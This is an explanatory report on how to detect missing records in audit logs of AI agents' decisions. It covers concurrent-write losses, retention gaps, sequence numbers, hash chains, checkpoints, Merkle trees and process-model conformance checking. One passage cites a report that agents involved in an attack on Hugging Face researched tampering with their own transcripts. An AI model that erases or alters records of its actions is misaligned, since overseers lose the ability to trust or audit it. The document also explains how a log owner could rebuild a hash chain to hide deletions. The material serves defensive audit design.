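Writing to a disk is slow, so programs often hold new records in a buffer, a temporary store in memory, and write them out in batches. If events arrive faster than the program can write them, the buffer fills up, and the program must either make the agent wait or discard records. A crash destroys whatever is still in the buffer, so the missing records are the ones from just before the crash, which an investigator probably needs most.

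Records can also disappear when several programs write to one log file at the same time. One program may overwrite another's entry, or two entries may run together into a line that no software can read. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured such losses in a system that reviews an AI agent's proposed actions and logs each review, execution and outcome. When actions arrived one after another, the log covered 100 percent of them. With several writers at once, it lost a large share of the records:

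| Programs writing at once | Records lost | Chance that all eight records of a decision survive |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 44% |
| 4 | 21.93% | 14% |
| 8 | 31.32% | 5% |

The last column is calculated for the credit case. If the log loses a share *p* of all records and the losses are independent, a chain of eight records stays complete with probability (1 − *p*)⁸. Real losses probably cluster, which would leave more chains intact, but even a modest loss rate can leave most decisions with incomplete chains when each decision needs many records.

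Jing also found 12 "torn", or broken, lines in the file. The system's reading software skipped malformed lines without warning, so a damaged record was effectively missing unless someone ran a separate check to count such lines. The repair combined a lock that lets only one program write at a time, a single write operation for each record, and a command that forces the record onto the disk before the program continues. With the repair, no records were lost in five repetitions each with one, two, four and eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

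Jing worked alone on one Windows computer, using software he designed himself, so his percentages can't be used to predict what another system would lose. The same log had 100 percent coverage in a sequential test but lost nearly a third of its records with eight writers, so a coverage figure means little unless the test had as many simultaneous writers as the real system.

A company can also set its software to stop whenever it cannot write a record. Jing's benchmark includes 32 deliberate faults, including a log the system could not write to, and the system stopped safely in 87.5 percent of these cases. For the lender, this rule would mean that a logging failure delays applicants. That delay may be acceptable when the action is a refusal of credit, but not when it is an urgent payment.

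### Identifiers lost between systems

Sometimes every event has a record, but nobody can tell which records belong together. This happens when one program fails to pass the correlation identifier to the next, which then typically starts a new trace with a new identifier. The sender's trace seems to stop where the two programs connect, and the receiver's seems to begin there with no known origin.

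An agent's work crosses many such boundaries. Surapani and colleagues divide the parties involved in an agent's action into five layers: the human user, the company that operates the agent, the main agent that plans the work, the sub-agents that do parts of it, and the tools or services they call. They note that sub-agents can have their own memories and credentials. Each layer may also keep its own log with its own numbering.

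Suppose the lender's mail system files letters by customer number and does not store the application number. If someone applies twice in one week and the lender refuses both applications, the lender can show that it sent two letters, but R8 no longer identifies which one was for A-2041. The lender cannot fix the same problem in the credit bureau's records alone, because it can send A-2041 with its query but the bureau decides whether to store that number. If the bureau keeps only its own reference, the lender needs to save that reference in R3, or neither company will be able to match its records to the other's with certainty.

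### Records that companies choose not to keep

Storing and searching logs costs money, so many companies keep fewer records. According to Help Net Security's *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach*, they shorten storage periods, keep only a sample of common logs and stop collecting kinds of data that seem repetitive.

The damage from sampling depends on whether the software selects whole applications or individual records. Suppose the lender keeps 10 percent of its records. If the software selects whole applications, about one in ten has a full chain and the rest have no records. If it selects individual records, the chance of keeping all eight for an application is 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. Either method can be adequate for measuring average response time, but not for resolving a dispute about one decision, because the lender has usually chosen which records to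 keep before it knows which applicant will complain.

Figures on how much log data companies discard come mainly from vendors. For Dynatrace's *The State of Log Management 2026*, a research firm surveyed 450 senior leaders at companies with annual revenue of at least $750 million in January and February 2026. Nearly half of organisations reported discarding logs or never collecting them, and those organisations excluded an average of 86 percent of their log data. Respondents also reported that AI workloads had increased their log volume by 93 percent in twelve months.

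Dynatrace sells log-management software and benefits if companies worry about this. The summary at the top of its press release omits the "nearly half", so the 86 percent reads as an average for all organisations. If the remaining companies discarded nothing, the overall average would be closer to 43 percent. The survey also covers logs of every kind, most of which are unrelated to AI decisions. It is decent evidence that large companies deliberately discard logs in bulk, but it doesn't show what share of AI decisions have an incomplete chain.

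### Expired and deleted records

Companies usually keep logs for a limited time, after which the system deletes or overwrites them. A complete chain can therefore develop a gap long after the decision. Different systems often have different limits, so a chain may lose its records one at a time. If the lender kept its agent's log for a year and its mail system's log for thirty days, and an applicant complained after two months, R8 would be gone but R7 would remain.

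In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue says that when her team investigates employees' unauthorized use of AI tools, firewall records of connections to services such as ChatGPT and Claude are likely to disappear first and are often gone before the team arrives. These records can also be the clearest evidence of what data left the company and when. Wityak adds that clients who believed they had logs have repeatedly taken three days to answer a request for them, then reported that they could not find them or had never stored them. This is one practitioner's experience, from a company that sells incident response, and she gives no counts. Still, it suggests that a written logging policy is weak evidence that the logs exist.

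A model provider may keep its own copy of each prompt and response, but the terms of the customer's account determine for how long. Some calls may never have been stored at all. When Dai and colleagues asked a provider for its copies, it returned all 708 calls from three harnesses but only 426 of 584 from two others.

Routine deletion, such as that of the crash snapshot in the Tesla car, need not be an attempt to hide something. Help Net Security points out that the staff who set storage limits are responsible for spending and often work in a different team from the investigators who later need the logs. They may not know that a record they consider repetitive is the only evidence of an approval. Removal can also be deliberate, and the AI system itself may attempt it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that agents involved in the attack on the AI platform Hugging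 Face researched ways to tamper with their own transcripts.

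## Which gaps do identifiers, links and hashes reveal?

An auditor who has only the lender's log can still find some gaps, because a well-designed record holds information about the records around it. Simple checks on numbers, links and timing reveal gaps left by accidents such as crashes and full buffers. Cryptographic checks also make it harder to remove a record on purpose.

### Sequence numbers

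Suppose the lender's harness numbers the events in application A-2041 consecutively. If the log contains 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8, the auditor knows that record 6 is missing.

Sequence numbers reveal a missing record only if the harness assigns them before anything can drop the record. If it numbers records as it writes them to disk, after filters and sampling have removed some, the refusal becomes number 6 and the letter number 7. The log then runs from 1 to 7 without a break, and nothing in it shows that the review is missing. An unbroken sequence is therefore good evidence only if the auditor knows where the software assigns the numbers.

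The scope of the counter also affects what an auditor can detect. If each application has its own counter, a gap identifies the affected application, but an application that lost all its records leaves no gap. If the whole log shares one counter, the same loss leaves eight missing numbers, but the auditor cannot tell from the numbers alone which application they belonged to.

Some gaps in the numbering do not indicate a lost record, because many databases use up a number when they start to write a record and do not reuse it if the write fails. Numbering also cannot reveal a loss at the end of the log, because no later number shows that the sequence should have continued.

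### Parent links that point to nothing

The refusal, R7, lists R6 as its parent, but the log has no R6. Monitoring products look for such dangling links automatically. Honeycomb's documentation describes spans whose listed parent identifier matches no span in the trace, and Splunk puts an orange dot beside such a span. Splunk says the parent may be missing because the system is still collecting the trace or some of the software does not send its spans. Google Cloud tells customers to expect incomplete traces if they use random sampling or exceed their quota. A dangling link is therefore strong evidence that the auditor lacks a record, but it only weakly indicates why the record is missing.

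Only the child's record holds the link to its parent, so what the check can detect depends on how the software links events. In the credit example, each event links to the one before it, so losing any of the first seven records leaves a dangling link, and only the loss of R8 goes undetected. But a trace usually links each step to the step that called it, rather than to the previous step. The lender's harness might make all eight events children of a single root span named "process application". Any of the eight records could then be lost without leaving a dangling link, because none of the events is a parent.

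Even in the original example, R7 points to R6 only because the harness reserved that identifier when it requested the review. If the harness had used the last saved record as the parent, R7 would point to R5 and the chain would look complete.

### Starts without ends

Software can also write one record when a step begins and another when it ends. The lender's harness might log "review requested" when it sends the file to the reviewer and "review finished" when the answer comes back. If the log has only the request, the auditor knows that the review began and its outcome is missing.

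An OpenTelemetry span has a start time and an end time, but software cannot export it until the step is complete, as Newberg (2024), the co-founder of the monitoring company Embrace, points out in a blog post. If the reviewer needs two hours and the harness crashes after one, the log has no span for the review. Some products do show unfinished work. In Braintrust, a logging product, a trace can stay "in progress" indefinitely if the program stops before it sends its buffered records or if its code never ends the span, according to the help page *Traces appear empty or stuck in progress*.

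A start record with no matching end record does not prove that the step failed. *CATP* (Zhou, 2026) describes a program that checks a coding agent's actions against a policy and records each decision before the action runs. Zhou tested it with the real Claude Code and Codex software, using scripted tool calls in place of a model's choices. The four actions that the policy denied had a start record and no end record, which was correct because they never ran. But Codex also sent no end event for a file edit that the policy had allowed, although the edit went through. An auditor could tell from the recorded decision that the edit was allowed, but would have to check the file to confirm that it had happened.

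### Heartbeats

Suppose the lender's log shows no applications between 14:00 and 16:00. Perhaps none arrived, or perhaps the logging software was down. A heartbeat, a record that the software writes at fixed intervals even when nothing has happened, can distinguish these cases. At one heartbeat every five minutes, the log should contain about 24 for those two hours. If they are there, the software was running, but if they are missing, the auditor can't tell from the log what happened during that time.

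Heartbeats need to pass through the same buffers and network connections as ordinary records, or they may keep arriving while those records are lost. They are more useful if each includes the latest sequence number. A heartbeat giving the latest number as 8 would reveal the loss of R8, which neither the numbering nor the parent links can do.

A working logger may still miss events. SWE-agent could have written an unbroken series of heartbeats while leaving refused replies out of its saved record. These simple checks are also reliable only if nobody is hiding anything. An employee who can edit the log could delete R6, renumber the later records and change R7's parent to R5.

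### Hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, and for a good function such as SHA-256 nobody can feasibly find two inputs that share one. *QCIVET* (2026), a framework for checking computing pipelines that combine quantum and ordinary computers, uses the standard construction for a hash chain, which in general notation is

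*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the content of record *i*, *H* is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and *h*₀ is a public starting value.

Suppose instead that the reviewer's decision did produce a record, but someone later deleted it. The auditor recomputes each fingerprint starting from *h*₀, and the results match the stored values up to *h*₅. The next surviving record is R7, so the auditor computes *H*(*h*₅ ‖ *e*₇). But the harness computed *h*₇ = *H*(*h*₆ ‖ *e*₇), so the two values differ and the check fails at R7.

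In the original example, however, the harness never wrote R6. It computed R7's fingerprint from *h*₅, so the chain still verifies.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design in which a separate machine authorises an agent's actions, adds sequence numbers to the hash chain. Its checking software distinguishes between a missing number, a wrong link to the previous record and a record whose content no longer matches its fingerprint. This gives an investigator an early indication of whether someone removed a record or edited one.

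Routine deletion would also break a simple chain, because an expired record leaves the same gap as a stolen one. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by computing each record's fingerprint from the decision and a fingerprint of the sensitive content, not from the encrypted content. When the retention period ends, the software erases the content, keeps the record and logs the erasure. If the lender did the same, an auditor could still confirm the outcome of an old review but could no longer read the reviewer's notes.

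Hashing cannot restore details that the software has already dropped. Zhou gave CATP two artificial commands for Codex, one with the single argument "a b" and one with the separate arguments "a" and "b". CATP joined the arguments with spaces before hashing, so both commands had the same record and hash, even though they print different text.

### Two ways around a hash chain

Deleting the last records does not break the chain. If someone removes R7 and R8, the fingerprints up to *h*₆ still match. *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, gives the general reason: every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. A shortened log therefore looks the same as one that never had more records.

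Someone with full control of the log can also rebuild the chain. Computing a hash takes no secret, so after deleting R6 they can calculate new values for the later records:

*h*′₇ = *H*(*h*₅ ‖ *e*₇)  
*h*′₈ = *H*(*h*′₇ ‖ *e*₈)

The new chain verifies, and even for a million records the work takes a computer very little time.

A keyed hash makes rebuilding harder because the calculation also needs a secret key. According to *BioFirewall*, this also protects the log against an intruder who can change it but does not have the key. It does not stop the lender, which has the key, and it does not reveal that a log has been shortened. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), which analyses AI agents that run in long loops, includes each record's position in its keyed hash, but its security proof still needs a separately authenticated record of the log's length to detect records missing from the end.

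### Checkpoints

A checkpoint closes both loopholes for records made before it. The lender regularly sends the latest fingerprint and the record count to someone who does not run the log, such as an outside auditor. If the lender later presents a shorter or rebuilt log, it will not match the checkpoint.

Zhou tested this on a log of 600 entries, with checkpoints at entries 200 and 400:

| Change to the log | Hash chain alone | With the checkpoint at entry 400 |
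|---|---|---|
| Cut to 550 entries | Passes | Passes |
| Cut to 350 entries | Passes | Fails |
| Entry 100 rewritten | Fails | Fails |

The cut to 550 goes unnoticed because it removes only entries written after the last checkpoint. The number of records at risk just before the next checkpoint is the event rate multiplied by the interval. At one event per second and one checkpoint per hour, that is

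1 × 3,600 = 3,600 records

With eight events per application and hourly checkpoints, the lender could remove up to 3,600 records, or 450 whole decisions. At a random moment within the hour, an average of half that number is exposed. With daily checkpoints, the maximum rises to 86,400 records. If the lender deletes records and rebuilds the chain before the next checkpoint, that checkpoint will confirm the altered version.

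More frequent checkpoints can be cheap. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) publish checkpoints on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. They estimate that 100,000 events would cost $2.30 with a checkpoint every 100 events and $22.95 with one every ten. At one event per second, the cheaper option leaves at most 100 seconds of records at risk and costs about eight cents an hour. These figures combine measured network usage with assumed prices, and transaction fees vary.

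Checkpoints can arrive later than the configured interval requires. Zhou notes that a failed publication lengthens the unprotected period, and that CATP prepares checkpoints but leaves the operator to publish them. The operator could also delay one on purpose, so someone outside needs to notice when a checkpoint is late.

According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, a hash chain with storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for an internal audit, without a blockchain. If two parties have already agreed on an auditor, a trusted timestamping service may be simpler and cheaper than a blockchain. The researchers see blockchains as useful mainly in disputes between organisations that never agreed on a neutral party.

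### Merkle trees

To verify one record in a hash chain, an auditor may have to recompute a long stretch of the log. A Merkle tree requires much less recomputation. The software hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing and hashing until only one value, the root, remains. A checkpoint can then consist of the root and the number of records.

Suppose again that all eight credit records exist. Their hashes are *L*₁ to *L*₈, and *L*₁₋₄ is the combined hash of the first four. To prove that R6 is in the tree, the lender supplies the record and three hashes:

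1. The auditor hashes R6 to get *L*₆ and combines it with *L*₅ to get *L*₅₋₆.
2. The auditor combines *L*₅₋₆ with *L*₇₋₈ to get *L*₅₋₈.
3. The auditor combines *L*₁₋₄ with *L*₅₋₈ to get the root and compares it with the checkpoint.

This is an inclusion proof. Each additional hash doubles the number of records the tree can hold, so the number of hashes in a proof is the base-2 logarithm of the number of records, rounded up. For a million records, log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9, so a proof takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. An applicant could check that her refusal is in the log without seeing anyone else's record.

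A consistency proof shows that a later log still contains everything in an earlier one, in the same order. Suppose an outside auditor received the root *L*₁₋₄ in a checkpoint after event 4. After event 8, the lender supplies *L*₅₋₈, and the auditor checks that the two hashes combine to give the new root. If the lender had changed or removed any of the first four records, the new root would not match. In a large log, this proof is at most a few dozen hashes long.

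Inclusion proofs do not show that the lender has handed over every record, because it could supply valid proofs for seven of the eight and withhold R6. To rule this out, the auditor needs the full list of record hashes to recompute the root and count the entries.

### The claim to prove completeness

*Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes combining these methods for records of AI decisions. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Kamimura submitted this version as an individual in July 2026. It expires on 22 January 2027 and defines no new protocol.

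Under the proposal, the lender would sign each record and submit it to a transparency service, which keeps a log that only accepts additions. The service would add the record to a Merkle tree and return a receipt with an inclusion proof. It would also publish the tree's root to outside systems, perhaps hourly or daily. Auditors could then check inclusion and consistency proofs without trusting the lender.

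Kamimura correctly observes that many logs can prove integrity but not completeness, and says that VAP would let auditors verify that "no records have been omitted". In the credit case, this depends on how the review record went missing:

| What happened to the review record | Merkle proofs | Sequence numbers |
|---|---|---|
| The service accepted it, published a root and later removed it | Fail | Show a gap |
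| The harness gave it number 6 but never submitted it | Pass | Show a gap |
| The harness never created it or gave it a number | Pass | Show no gap |

The proofs cover only the records that the lender submitted, not events that were never recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves this limit for signatures, hash chains and checkpoints. Dai and colleagues found that a harness's own hash chain still verified on 28 records they had falsified.

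Only consecutive numbers reveal a missing record, so the draft's advice on numbering also needs a correction. It suggests that either rising sequence numbers or UUID v7 identifiers, which begin with a timestamp, can help to reveal gaps. But if three records have timestamps of 10:01, 10:04 and 10:09, nothing shows whether there was once a fourth at 10:06.

Kamimura takes Certificate Transparency as a model. It is a system of public logs for the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity. But major web browsers enforce the use of those logs by rejecting certificates that lack proof of logging, so an unlogged certificate is of little use. Kamimura lists this enforcement among the reasons for the system's success, mainly as an incentive to adopt it.

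The lender could copy the idea by programming its mail system to send a refusal letter only if it has a receipt for the review record. If R6 were missing, the letter would not go out. This would do more for completeness than a Merkle proof, but only for steps that a later system checks. It would not help with a model reply that the harness rejected, because no later step needs a receipt for that reply.

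VAP would still improve on an ordinary log. An auditor with the full list could confirm that the lender had handed over every record it submitted, so the lender couldn't hand over only the flattering ones. The service could still show different logs to different people. Kamimura acknowledges that the tools for detecting this in Certificate Transparency never came into wide use, and leaves the problem to the more specific standards that would build on VAP.

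### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues built and tested Agent Flight Recorder, a system with a narrower aim. It stores eight kinds of information about each action: what the model proposed, which policies the software checked, whether a person approved, what ran, what changed, which data the agent used, which code was loaded and who delegated the task. Unlike PROV-AGENT and the OpenTelemetry conventions, it has a dedicated field for human approval. If that field were empty for the refusal in event 7, an auditor would notice at once.

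The recorder puts the events in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree over each batch, typically of 100 events. It then links the batches:

*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

Here *M*ₜ is the Merkle root of batch *t*, and *R*ₜ is the value the system publishes on the blockchain. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next batch no longer matches the one before it.

To test detection, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten positions:

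| Type of tampering | Hash chain | With Merkle batches | With blockchain checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Changing the order | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presenting a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed edits and deletions only at the last position, where no later record would expose the change. The perfect scores are limited evidence because each is based on ten positions in a single run. They also depend on the verifier having the evidence to compare against, and Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting that a log was cut short after a break-in requires a copy on another machine.

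They also state that completeness is not one of the system's goals. The recorder misses any action that bypasses the software feeding it, and if someone suppresses a single event before it reaches the recorder, the log does not show that it is missing. They suggest running the feeding software on hardware that can prove which code is running, so that a verifier could check that nobody had altered it to skip events. They have not built this part, and it would still not cover actions that bypass the software.

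### What the checks cost

The published timings measure different things, so they cannot rank the systems, but they do show how small the delay can be.

| System | What the timing covers | Median delay added per action |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | Formatting, hashing and batching, compared with plain logging | About 0.03 milliseconds |
| Aegis | The full check before a tool call, including a network request and a policy decision | 8.3 milliseconds |
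| CATP | Policy check and forced writes to disk | About 85 milliseconds |

The system in *Agent Flight Recorder* takes a median of about 48 microseconds per event, about 27 more than the 20.3 microseconds that plain logging took in the same test. The paper's summary gives the full 48 as the added time. On 38 events from real SWE-agent runs, the added time was about 14 microseconds. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. The slowest 1 percent of events took about 30 milliseconds or more, because the recorder seals a batch and signs a blockchain transaction after every hundredth event. These times do not include sending the transaction.

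The figure that Nian and colleagues report for Aegis covers far more than logging. In their test, 99 percent of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. CATP is slower partly because it waits until each record is safely on disk before it lets the action proceed. Its 85 milliseconds rise to about 230 when the time to start the program is included. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, reports that the policy decision alone took single-digit microseconds in a test version of another system.

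Even at CATP's rate, eight events would add about 0.7 seconds to a credit decision. That delay is small when a person takes two hours to review the file, but it could matter for an agent that makes thousands of quick calls.

### Which check catches which gap

The table applies to a lender that keeps one log with one counter for all applications, links each event to the one before it, and assigns numbers and writes start records before anything can go missing. If no code records an event, it has no number and no start record, so only a link from another record could reveal it. The columns for numbers, links, pairs and heartbeats also apply only if nobody has edited the log to hide the gap.

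"If removed" means the check works only if the missing item was once in the log and nobody rebuilt the chain after removing it. "If covered" means the item was in the log when a checkpoint was made. The last column applies to both hash chains and Merkle trees.

| Shape of gap | Numbers | Parent links | Start and end pairs | Heartbeats | Hash chain alone | With checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
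| Missing start (R1) | Yes | Yes | If one half survives | If the logger was down | If removed | If covered |
| Missing middle (R6) | Yes | Yes | If one half survives | If the logger was down | If removed | If covered |
| Cut-off end (R8 and everything after it) | No | No | If the start survives | Yes, once one is overdue | No | If covered |
| Missing branch (the fraud check) | Yes | No | If one half survives | If the logger was down | If removed | If covered |
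| Missing field (the reviewer's name) | No | No | No | No | If removed | If covered |
| Whole run absent | Yes | No | No | If the logger was down | If removed | If covered |

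## How does a model of the expected steps reveal a missing one?

Checks on identifiers, links and hashes miss the absent review if the lender's harness never reserved a number or an identifier for it. An auditor who knows that referred applications must go to a reviewer would still notice that the review is missing. Conformance checking automates this by comparing the log with a process model, a formal description of the steps that must occur and their order. The technique comes from process mining, a field that uses event logs to study how organisations work.

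### Aligning the credit log with a process model

Suppose the lender's process model allows two results for the policy check. If the application passes, the software can approve or refuse it at once. If the check refers the application to a reviewer, the reviewer must decide before the software can approve or refuse it. In both cases a letter follows.

An alignment matches the log, step by step, to one path through the process model. *DeepAlign* (Nolle, Seeliger and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition. A synchronous move is a step that appears in both the log and the model. A model move is a step that the model requires but the log lacks, and a log move is a record that the model does not allow at that point. The symbol ≫ marks the empty side of a model or log move. The best alignment has the fewest model and log moves in total.

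| Step | Log | Process model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Received | Received | 0 |
| 2 | Bureau queried | Bureau queried | 0 |
| 3 | Bureau replied | Bureau replied | 0 |
| 4 | Scored | Scored | 0 |
| 5 | Referred | Referred | 0 |
| 6 | ≫ | Reviewer decided | 1 |
| 7 | Refused | Refused | 0 |
| 8 | Letter sent | Letter sent | 0 |

The total cost is 1, and the model move at step 6 shows what is missing and where. The software also has to evaluate other explanations. For example, the application could have passed the policy check, and R5 could be wrong. That explanation needs a log move for "referred" and a model move for "passed", so its total cost is 2, and the algorithm selects the missing review instead.

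The penalties reflect an assumption about which errors are likely. In *Improving Documentation by Repairing Event Logs*, Rogge-Solti, Mans and colleagues (2013) assign a penalty of 1,000 to a log move and little or none to a model move, because they trust the existing records and expect others to be missing. An auditor who suspected that someone had falsified R5 would need different penalties.

The result also depends on how much detail R5 contains. If it read only "policy check completed", the log would fit the "passed" path perfectly and the alignment would show no missing step. Rogge-Solti and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their method, which can detect a missing event on an optional path only if at least one record shows that the process took that path.

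The process model requires a letter after every refusal, so alignment reveals the loss of R8, which numbering and parent links miss. But alignment cannot find an application that has no records at all, and if the model lists only steps, it cannot reveal a missing reviewer's name.

### Gaps in a Petri net

Many process models take the form of a Petri net, a diagram in which each step removes tokens from certain places and puts tokens in others. A step can occur only when all its input places hold a token. Wang, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Recovery of Missing Events*, use this to define a gap. Let *s*• be the places that hold tokens after the recorded sequence *s*, and let •*e* be the input places of the next recorded event *e*. There is a gap between *s* and *e* if

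•*e* ⊄ *s*•

After the first five credit events, the only token is in the place that means "awaiting review". The model allows a refusal only when there is a token in "ready for outcome", so at least one event is missing between R5 and R7.

Wang and colleagues look for the smallest set of added events that makes the log fit the model. They prove this problem is NP-hard when the process contains choices, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Their shortcuts make the search up to 100,000 times faster than an earlier method.

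The smallest repair can understate what is missing. If the reviewer sent A-2041 back for a second score and then reviewed it again, but none of this was recorded, the best alignment would still show only one missing step. Wang and colleagues defend the smallest repair with data from a train manufacturer, where at least 47.66 percent of events were missing from 4,470 sequences. If each event has that chance of being absent, the probability of losing all five steps of a five-step loop is 0.4766⁵, or about 2.5 percent. This calculation assumes that events go missing independently, but all five can be lost together if the system crashes or if no code records the loop.

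### Rules for the steps that matter

A full process model takes time to write, and an auditor may care about only a few of its steps. Declarative rules cover those steps and leave everything else open. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, apply such rules to AI agents, building on DECLARE, an earlier rule language for business processes. Their rules use temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. In standard notation, the lender's rule that no refusal may follow a review request without a reviewer's decision is

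G(request → (¬refusal W decision))

G means "at every point in the run", ¬ means "no", and W means "until, if that ever happens". The log for A-2041 violates the rule at R7.

A harness can check this rule while events arrive. Before each tool call, it adds the proposed call to the record so far and tests the result, so it could stop the refusal before it took effect. A rule such as "Every review request must eventually receive a decision" cannot fail while the run continues, because the reviewer may still answer, so Elkoussy and Perez check such rules only after the run has ended. Adding a deadline makes it possible to detect a violation during the run. Huang and Wang (2020), in *Event Data Quality*, describe a train manufacturer's rule that proofreading must take place between 1 and 30 minutes after a drawing is submitted. If the lender gave reviewers two days, software could report a missing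 decision on the third day.

Elkoussy and Perez tested live checks on seven language models, with 360 runs per model in each setting. In one setting, the harness blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the agent, which improved compliance for five of the seven models. But if the agent repeated the call with the same arguments, the harness let it through. That would not suit the lender, because its agent could issue an unreviewed refusal by trying twice.

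In *AgentLTL*, a run either satisfies a rule or violates it. If the reviewer did decide on A-2041 but the harness lost the record, the check would report a violation even though the lender had followed its own policy. Nian and colleagues' framework has a third result, "undecidable", which is more accurate here.

### Tests on logs with missing events

Rogge-Solti and colleagues studied records from a Dutch clinic where nurses entered the steps of each surgical patient's treatment in a spreadsheet. Of the 1,310 cases, 570 fitted the process model perfectly, and the other 740 (56 percent) lacked one or more events.

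To test their method, the researchers deleted events at random from the 570 complete cases and tried to restore them. The process has twelve required steps and two optional ones. Even after heavy deletion, the method restored nearly all twelve required steps, but it could not restore an optional step that had left no record. When about 30 percent of events were missing from a simulated process with choices, loops and parallel steps, the method could restore the right steps, but not always in the right order.

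*DeepAlign* trains two neural networks on the log, so it does not need a process model. One network predicts the next event and the other predicts the previous one. The method then aligns each case with the most probable sequence. On 252 artificial logs, in which between 10 and 90 percent of cases contained errors, it scored 0.957 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. The best comparable method scored 0.641. These scores also cover inserted, repeated and mistimed steps, so they do not show how well either method detects missing steps alone.

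*DeepAlign* learns from the log, so it could find one lost review among thousands of recorded ones, but it could not find a step that the lender has never logged. If no code records reviews, every referred application in the log goes straight from referral to decision, and the networks will learn that sequence as normal. A process model written from the lender's policy could reveal both kinds of missing step.

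Dissegna, Di Francescomarino and Ronzani (2025), in *Graph-based Event Log Repair*, worked with data closer to the credit example, a log of 13,087 loan applications at a Dutch financial institution. They removed events, marked the gaps and used a neural network to predict the missing steps. When they removed every second event, the network predicted 83 to 85 percent of the missing steps correctly. When each event had a 50 percent chance of removal, which left longer gaps, the figure fell to 58 percent, compared with 29 percent for an earlier method. The earlier method did better on four of the six logs they used when removal was random. Because the network received the position of every gap, these figures don't measure how well it can find gaps.

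### Was the step unlogged or never taken?

Rogge-Solti and colleagues explain that they had to delete events themselves because, with real gaps, nobody knows whether the events did not happen or merely went unrecorded. Every deleted step in their test had therefore taken place, so the test shows how well the method restores lost records, but not whether it can distinguish a lost record from a skipped step.

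Some methods assume that staff followed the process. *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (2016) describes a log that lacks the step every run must begin with. Under this assumption, the step must have happened and its record must be missing. An auditor cannot reason this way about A-2041, because the audit has to establish whether the lender followed its process. Rogge-Solti and colleagues make a similar assumption and advise using their method with care, since it suits only standardised processes with few real deviations.

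The assumption is safe when later events would have been impossible without the missing one. If a hospital recorded that a patient left the operating room, the patient must have entered it. But surgery can go ahead without preventive antibiotics, so a missing antibiotic record could mean that nobody gave them or that nobody recorded them. In the credit case, the bureau's reply is good evidence that someone sent a query, even if R2 is lost. The refusal is much weaker evidence of a review, because software can issue a refusal without a review.

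For steps like the review, the likelier explanation depends on how often people skip the step and how often the log loses it. Suppose the lender refers 10,000 applications, reviewers skip 1 percent of them, and the software fails to log 0.5 percent of completed reviews:

- Skipped reviews: 10,000 × 0.01 = 100
- Completed but unlogged reviews: 9,900 × 0.005 = 49.5
- Absent records: 100 + 49.5 = 149.5

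About a third of the absent records (49.5 / 149.5 = 33 percent) therefore hide a review that took place. In general, if *s* is the share of reviews skipped and *u* is the share of completed reviews that go unlogged, the probability that an absent record hides a completed review is

(1 − *s*)*u* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*u*)

| Reviews skipped | Completed reviews unlogged | Absent records per 10,000 cases | Share that hide a completed review |
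|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 105 | 5% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 150 | 33% |
| 1% | 9.66% | 1,056 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 60 | 83% |

The third row uses the loss rate that Jing measured when two programs wrote to one log. In the last row, the reviewers are more careful than in the second and the lender has fewer absent records, but most of those absences are now false alarms.

In the original example, the lender's log would show only that 1.495 percent of review records are absent, not how often reviewers skipped a case or how often the log lost a record. The total would be the same if reviewers skipped 1.495 percent of cases and the log lost nothing, or if they skipped none and the log lost 1.495 percent. An auditor needs evidence from outside the log to separate the two rates.

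Average rates can also mislead about a particular case. A reviewer who barely glanced at a file may be less likely to record the review than one who read it carefully, and someone who deletes records will choose which ones to remove. Rogge-Solti and colleagues exclude situations where a record's chance of being lost depends on what it would have contained.

Timing sometimes helps show whether a review took place. If the refusal followed the referral by two seconds, nobody had time to read the file. If two hours passed, a review was possible, and records of the reviewer's other work could help show how likely it was. *Inferring Unobserved Events in Systems With Shared Resources and Queues* (2021) calculates the earliest and latest possible times of an unrecorded event from the recorded events of other cases that needed the same people or machines. If the lender's only reviewer was busy with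 other files for the whole two hours, a review of A-2041 is unlikely.

### Entry, exit and skip records

The lender can make a missing record easier to interpret by logging more than the outcome of each step. For example, it could log a marker at the start and end of each phase, as Nian and colleagues suggest. The review's start marker must show that the reviewer opened the file. R5 cannot serve as that marker because it records only the policy check's request for a review.

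A third kind of record covers steps that did not happen. If the lender's software allows a referred application to bypass the reviewer, for example because the applicant withdrew, it can write "review skipped" with the reason. Every referred application should then have at least one record from the review phase:

| Records from the review phase | What an auditor can infer |
|---|---|
| Opened and decided | The reviewer opened the file and made a decision |
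| Opened only | The review began, but it was unfinished or its outcome went unlogged |
| Decided only | The reviewer made a decision, and the entry record is missing |
| Skipped, with a reason | Nobody reviewed the application |
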